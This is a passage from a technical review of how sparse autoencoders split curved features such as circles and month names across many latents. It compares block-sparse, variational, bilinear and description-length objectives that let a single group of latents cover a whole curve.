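*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also trains L1, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and hierarchical TopK SAEs. It studies how much the learned features depend on the random seed rather than how finely they cover a curve.

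### Near-identical neighbours in Gemma Scope and Inception-v1

Michaud and colleagues looked for tiling without choosing a curve in advance, by checking for latents with nearly identical decoder directions. They found few such pairs in Gemma Scope, and in the SAE they examined closely, one latent in each pair was dead. Many of the live latents in these pairs responded to single digits or single letters. Digits and letters have a natural order, so the pairs could conceivably be left over from a tiling that did not last, but they could equally be an accident of training.

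For their second test, they trained L1 SAEs with 7,680 latents on an early layer of Inception-v1, an image classifier. A meaningful fraction of the latents had a very similar neighbour. Tiling would make sense here, since edge orientation is a circular feature and dictionaries learned from images do tile it.

The contrast with Gemma Scope is only weak evidence that L1 encourages finer tiling than JumpReLU, because the two tests also differ in the model and the kind of data. In addition, the neighbours in Inception-v1 may be duplicates, which L1 does not discourage but a penalty on the number of active latents does.

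Comparing the latents' activations could distinguish between the two explanations. Duplicates should activate on the same inputs, while neighbours in a tiling should activate in turn as the input moves along the curve. A high cosine similarity between decoder directions is consistent with either explanation.

### Whether the two bodies of evidence conflict

The Gemma Scope and Llama results can both hold, even though the first shows little sign of tiling and the second shows curves spread over many latents, because the nearest-neighbour test misses coarse tilings. A centred circle needs 26 latents to pass the 0.97 mark, so the whole range estimated for Llama, 15 to 26 latents, would fall below that mark or only just reach it.

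The test is more sensitive for some other curves. On the circle at 45 degrees from its axis, 19 latents are enough to pass 0.97, because the fixed part of the feature brings the directions closer together. A line that spans 90 degrees, measured from the SAE's offset, needs only eight. So fine tilings of lines such as temperature or age should be easier to find than fine tilings of the weekday circle.

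This reasoning assumes that each latent represents only the curve. A latent for cold weather and its effects probably also represents some content that a latent for mild weather doesn't. If 10% of each direction's squared length is unrelated to the curve and to the neighbouring latent, the similarity between neighbours in a 24-latent tiling falls from 0.97 to 0.87. Once the unrelated share exceeds 3%, no pair can reach 0.97, even if both latents represent the same point on the curve.

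Bhalla and colleagues similarly argue that latents covering neighbouring regions need not have similar directions. They tested five ways of grouping latents, using the top three latents for each of colours, days and temperature. Cosine similarity between decoder directions failed to separate the three groups, while measures based on which latents fire together separated them well. But three latents per curve is a small sample, and the top three may lie far apart on the curve, in which case their directions would differ even if the full set of latents tiled it finely.

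A check on broader clusters gives stronger evidence. Dalili and Mahdavi took a published L1 SAE for Mistral 7B and linked every pair of decoder directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. For each linked cluster of more than three latents, they divided the number of latents by the number of dimensions that hold 80% of the cluster's variance. Eight latents spaced evenly around a circle would give a ratio of 4, and 24 would give 12. The median ratio was 1.67. Even equally spaced directions with no redundancy give between 1.25 and 1.5, because the measure ignores the last 20% of the variance. The typical cluster in this SAE is therefore not a tiled circle, though a few clusters could be.

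But the months of the year activate many latents in the same SAE. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents that respond to the names of months, and the 12 most important supplied only 28% of the total activation, on average about twice as much per latent as the other 65. Some of the 77 may represent dates or seasons more generally, but a code with one latent per month would concentrate far more of the activation in 12 latents.

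These results are compatible if real SAEs cover curves with a moderate number of broad latents that also carry other information. For example, ten latents cover the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is neither compact nor very fine coverage. A direct test would apply both methods to all the latents in one SAE that fire on the same curve, measuring how similar their directions are and how much of the curve each one covers.

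## Objectives that let one group of latents cover the whole curve

If SAEs tile curves because the objective penalizes each latent separately, penalizing a whole group of latents once should remove the reward for tiling. Several autoencoders from 2025 and 2026 make this change or a similar one, so they test the explanation as well as offering a remedy. In theory, the change removes the reward completely. Results from trained models mostly match the theory, although some models still split curves for unknown reasons.

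### Charging for a block

A block is a small set of perpendicular decoder directions that switch on and off together. Its coefficients may be negative, so two directions are enough to represent any point in a plane. One possible penalty on a block, known as the group lasso, is λ times the length of the block's coefficient vector.

For the point at angle t on the unit circle, the two coefficients are cos t and sin t, and the length is

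√(cos² t + sin² t) = 1

A single block has a penalty of 1 at every angle, while the average penalty for separate latents approaches 1 only as their number goes to infinity. The triangle inequality applies to blocks as it does to latents, so no arrangement of blocks can have a lower penalty than a single block.

The same happens when the objective counts active blocks instead of measuring them. One active block reconstructs any point on the circle with no error. Separate latents can match that only if there are infinitely many. The table compares the average losses, where a "unit" is a latent or a block.

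| Objective | 4 latents | 24 latents | Unlimited latents | One block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on size, λ = 0.1 | 0.1224 | 0.0980 | 0.0975 | 0.0975 |
| Price per active unit, μ = 0.1 | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One active unit, no penalty | 0.182 | 0.006 | 0 | 0 |

The group lasso also makes encoding easier. The best code shortens the vector formed by the two coordinates by λ/2 without changing its direction. A one-layer encoder with a block threshold can do this at every radius, so variation in strength doesn't cause the problems it causes for narrow latents.

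Curvature and intrinsic dimension also no longer matter. A block of three directions can represent an off-centre circle, a helix or an ordinary sphere, and the penalty at each point is λ times the point's length, which is again the minimum. The block only needs at least as many dimensions as the shape's embedding dimension.

This penalty no longer rewards splitting, but it doesn't discourage it either. Two blocks that span the same plane could each handle half of the circle, and the penalty would still be 1 at every point. Dalili and Mahdavi's Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA) does discourage splitting. It keeps a fixed number of blocks active and adds a nuclear-norm penalty on each block's matrix, which turns an input into the block's output. A second block on the same circle therefore adds a second matrix to the penalty. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the loss on the unit circle is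 0.19 for one block and at least 0.33 for two blocks that each take two opposite quarters.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove this for data spread evenly over a sphere of any dimension. At every global minimum, almost all the data goes to the same block, provided that only one block may be active for each input, the block is large enough and the penalty is not too strong. The theorem covers one feature at a time, and they leave open whether a trained encoder activates the right blocks when several features are present.

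### Circles in trained blocks

Fel and colleagues tested three kinds of "block-sparse featurizer" on their mixture of 128 known shapes. Two kinds keep the k longest blocks, and the third uses the group lasso. For each shape, they found the block whose firing best predicted the shape's presence and measured how well that block alone reconstructed it. The average R² was between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for the TopK SAE.

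The comparison is fairly clean because the TopK SAE had the same architecture, including signed coefficients, but with blocks of size one. But Fel and colleagues chose the best settings for each method from a sweep, so the figures show how blocks perform when well tuned.

Fel and colleagues' best example from a real network is the curve detectors of Inception-v1. Individual neurons and SAE latents each respond to a narrow range of curve orientations, but one 16-dimensional block stayed active at all orientations and traced a closed loop as the curve turned. A component that completes one cycle per full turn holds 59% of the loop's variance. Components that complete two and three cycles hold 18% and 12%, so the loop ripples. To check that the ripples were real, Fel and colleagues fed the block a plain circle plus noise of matching strength. The two higher frequencies then held only about 0.04%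 of the variance each.

SASA provides the main evidence from language models. Dalili and Mahdavi trained it on layer 8 of Mistral 7B and selected eight groups that respond to the names of months. Two of these groups supplied 67% of the total, measured by length, while the top twelve latents in the published L1 SAE supplied only 28%. Within SASA's strongest group, the average positions of the twelve months formed a complete ring in calendar order.

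This shows that a block can keep a circular arrangement together in a language model, but not that one block can cover a continuous curve, because the months may well be twelve separate states, as the weekdays seem to be seven. The model also uses the block's directions. When Dalili and Mahdavi removed them from the activation in prompts where a month should come next, the probability of a month name fell from 86% to 41%, while removing a different month-related group hardly changed it. The remaining 41% suggests that the model also has information about months outside the block.

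### Splits that remain

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) got less clear-cut results in an independent test, *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*. They trained one of Fel and colleagues' designs on a similar mixture of 64 line segments and 64 curved shapes. The model had 256 blocks of three dimensions, with four active to match the number of shapes in each input. Its average recovery was 0.77, against 0.36 for an SAE with the same number of parameters. Grouping the SAE's latents after training raised its score to 0.65.

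When the training was repeated with ten random seeds, segments, spheres, helices and tori nearly always ended up in one block. Circles split more often, and whether a given circle split depended on the seed. Shapes that split almost always did so between exactly two blocks. Every shape landed in a single block for at least one seed.

In these splits, the two blocks held different directions of the same shape and ended up almost perpendicular. This doesn't look like tiling, in which they would hold different stretches of the shape. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks started to specialise in the shape at about the same time, became somewhat similar, and then moved apart. The researchers suspect that training reinforced each block on whatever the other missed, but say they don't fully understand the process.

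With four active blocks for four shapes, shapes seem to split across blocks because training gets stuck, not because the objective favors splitting. Using two blocks on one shape leaves too few for the others, so giving each shape its own block would lower the error. When Jerpelea and Ananthram allowed eight active blocks, every shape split, which resembles the dilution in ordinary TopK SAEs with spare slots.

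Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, changes how blocks are selected. It goes through the blocks from longest to shortest and skips any whose directions overlap enough with those of a block it has already accepted. If two blocks start to overlap heavily, the one that has won more often keeps the shape permanently. On data where some shapes tended to occur together, this raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 0.77 to 0.90.

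The toy experiments support the explanation. With the same data, a typical curve went from many pieces to one or two when sparsity was applied to blocks of latents instead of single latents. The remaining splits are a separate training problem that a better objective alone may not solve.

### Choosing a block size

Blocks that are too small split features. The curve loop in Inception-v1 needs six dimensions for its three main frequencies. If each frequency's variance is split evenly between its two dimensions, a block of three could hold at most 68% of the total variance, and a block of four at most 77%. In GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi reduced their groups from six dimensions to two and measured how often other units represented a concept while its main units were weak or inactive. For families such as weekdays and colours, the rate rose from 24% to 43%.

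If blocks are too large, unrelated features can end up sharing one. Suppose that two ordinary features have length one and perpendicular directions. When both are present, the penalty is 2 if they are in separate blocks and √2, or about 1.41, if they share a block. If the objective instead counts active blocks, sharing reduces the count from two to one. Sharing doesn't increase the penalty when only one feature is present, so merging any two features that ever occur together lowers the total penalty, as long as they fit in one block.

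In practice, one block of latents can hold several features. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three line segments in one three-dimensional block. In Dalili and Mahdavi's study, one block of latents for GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons. These concepts are related and occupy different regions of the block, but someone who treats the block as one feature would have to notice the regions to tell them apart.

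Jerpelea and Ananthram tried the obvious solution of mixing one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks, but it failed with every selection rule they tested. Larger blocks tend to have longer coefficient vectors, so they were selected too often, and dividing by the expected length favored the smallest blocks instead. A good assignment of shapes to block sizes would have had a lower loss than blocks of equal size, but training didn't find it. Once a block had learned a shape, moving the shape to another block would have raised the loss for a long time.

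The nuclear norm helps somewhat because it lets a block leave some of its dimensions unused. In a synthetic test with known features, it reduced the effective dimension of groups matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, which is still far above one. Groups matched to eight-dimensional features stayed at 7.9.

SASA's reconstructions are also slightly worse. Dalili and Mahdavi replaced GPT-2's activations with reconstructions and scored the model's predictions on a scale where 0% corresponds to deleting the activations and 100% to leaving them unchanged. SASA scored 98.7%, while ordinary SAEs with the same number of decoder directions scored 99.6% to 99.7%. A language model was also slightly worse at describing when a SASA group would fire. But a single group predicted which member of a family was present, such as which weekday, with 86% accuracy, compared with 69% for up to six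 latents from the best ordinary SAE.

Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks suit images better than language, where features may be hierarchical or depend on time. The months result is weak evidence against this.

### Letting the number of active dimensions adapt

Another approach, from *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), avoids fixing the size in advance. It starts from the variational autoencoder, whose encoder gives each latent a value and an amount of random noise. The objective penalizes latents with little noise, because those carry information. An unneeded latent becomes pure noise, with a standard deviation σ of 1.

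In the standard version, the decoder has to ignore noisy latents on all inputs, so every input uses the same latents. In VAEase, Lu and colleagues multiply each latent by 1 − σ before decoding, which suppresses it on inputs where it is noisy and leaves it available for others.

They prove that, as the decoder's noise goes to zero, the best solution reconstructs the data perfectly, and the number of latents it uses on each manifold equals that manifold's intrinsic dimension. This is fewer than a subspace code needs because the theorem allows a nonlinear decoder, which can bend one coordinate into a curve.

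The theorem doesn't cover a circle, however, because it requires a smooth one-to-one match between the manifold and ordinary flat space. A single number that runs around the circle has to jump somewhere, so two neighbouring points get very different values. An open curve, such as one representing temperature, would qualify. The theorem also assumes that each datapoint lies on one manifold, but a language model's activations are sums of points from several.

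Lu and colleagues tested models on four curved manifolds, which they made in a 100-dimensional space by passing random noise through small neural networks. They counted how many latents were active on average over each manifold. All the models had nonlinear decoders.

| Intrinsic dimension | L1 | TopK | VAEase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 26 | 12 | 5 |
| 10 | 39 | 18 | 11 |
| 10 | 29 | 19 | 11 |

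The averages are taken over a whole manifold, so a tiling would give a high count. VAEase evidently used nearly the same few latents everywhere, and the other two did not. For a Pythia language model, Lu and colleagues compared only the number of active latents and the error, and didn't examine any curved feature. VAEase averaged 22.5 active latents and had a lower error than TopK with 30.

With a linear decoder, as in a standard SAE, the sparsity penalty still applies to each latent separately. Some incentive to cover the curve with many narrow latents probably remains, since a linear decoder can't map a single coordinate to a curve.

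### Quadratic latents

In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025), each latent multiplies two weighted sums of the input, and the autoencoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of the input's entries instead of the input itself. Adding latents together forms a more complex latent of the same kind.

For the circle, the latent can add the squares of the two coordinates, which gives the squared length of a two-dimensional block. This sum is cos² t + sin² t = 1, so the latent has the same activation all the way round. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* that one latent built from two directions can therefore capture a circle, and one built from three can capture a sphere.

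That is true of the plane but not of the position within it. For the point at angle t on the unit circle, the table of products contains cos² t, sin² t and two copies of cos t sin t. A latent that is constant around the circle can contribute only the average table, which has 1/2 in the two squared entries and 0 elsewhere. This accounts for half of the table's squared size. The other half depends on the angle and needs further latents. Even a perfect table is the same for opposite points, because reversing the sign of both coordinates leaves every product unchanged. Finding the position requires projecting the original activation onto the latent's plane, as both papers do in their plots.

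The evidence on curved features is exploratory. In the language model Qwen3-0.6B, Dooms and Gauderis found an off-centre circle for the first digits of years. They inspected about 50 candidates and showed only the most interesting, though they say roughly half had some nonlinear structure. In a Qwen 3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters, Dooms and colleagues found that latents combining several directions reconstructed the product table better than latents with one direction. Most of these combinations needed at most five dimensions. Neither paper tests the method on a known circle or changes the model's behaviour through a latent, so the support for circles is mainly algebraic.

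### Counting bits

The last route changes the measure of simplicity. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way to send activations to someone who already has the decoder. The message has to name the active latents and give a coefficient for each. With L0 active latents out of D, and B bits per coefficient, it takes at most

L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits

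An SAE for GPT-2 with 65 active latents out of 25,000, and 7 bits per coefficient, needs 1,405 bits per token. Without a charge for names, the sparsest choice would be one latent for every possible activation. For 128-token inputs, naming that latent takes about 2,000 bits, so extreme width no longer pays. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, apparently because they multiplied the two terms instead of adding them.)

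Description length does not necessarily discourage tiling. Suppose that an SAE has to represent 10,000 equally common circles, that one is present, and that each coefficient takes 7 bits. At that precision, an SAE that uses one active latent at a time needs about 300 latents per circle to match the accuracy of a two-dimensional block.

| Code for each circle | Names to choose from | Bits for names | Bits for coefficients | Total |
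|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate latents, two active | 40,000 | 30.6 | 14 | 44.6 |
| 300 narrow latents, one active | 3,000,000 | 21.5 | 7 | 28.5 |
| One block | 10,000 | 13.3 | 14 | 27.3 |

With ordinary latents, the tiling is much shorter than the subspace code, because the subspace code must also identify a second active latent. Description length then acts as another penalty on each active latent. The subspace code is shorter only when its latents form a block, and then by about one bit. The difference is small because the receiver can already infer the angle from which narrow latent is active, so the bits that identify that latent carry much the same information as the second coefficient.

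The lead can also vanish on a circle of constant radius, where a narrow latent's coefficient is almost always the same and an efficient code would use almost no bits for it. The tiling would then take about 21.5 bits. If just one of the 10,000 features were a tiled circle, the dictionary would need 299 extra names, which would make each equal-length name only 0.04 bits longer. This measure does penalize wide dictionaries, but the penalty only weakly discourages tiling one common curve.

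Ayonrinde and colleagues use description length to choose between SAEs trained in the usual way, not as a training objective. They tested it on images of handwritten digits, where the best SAE by this measure had latents for fairly long pen strokes. Wider SAEs had latents close to whole digits, and narrower SAEs had latents for small fragments. They mention group-sparse autoencoders as a promising case but don't test them, and they don't test any feature known to be curved.

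Fel and colleagues applied the measure to blocks, using activations from the vision model DINOv3. At an error of 20%, one of their designs gave shorter descriptions with blocks than with single directions at every width and sparsity they tried. The best block size was between two and four. This result fits the bit count above, but it is an average over all the features in the model, so we can't tell from it how any particular curve would be encoded.
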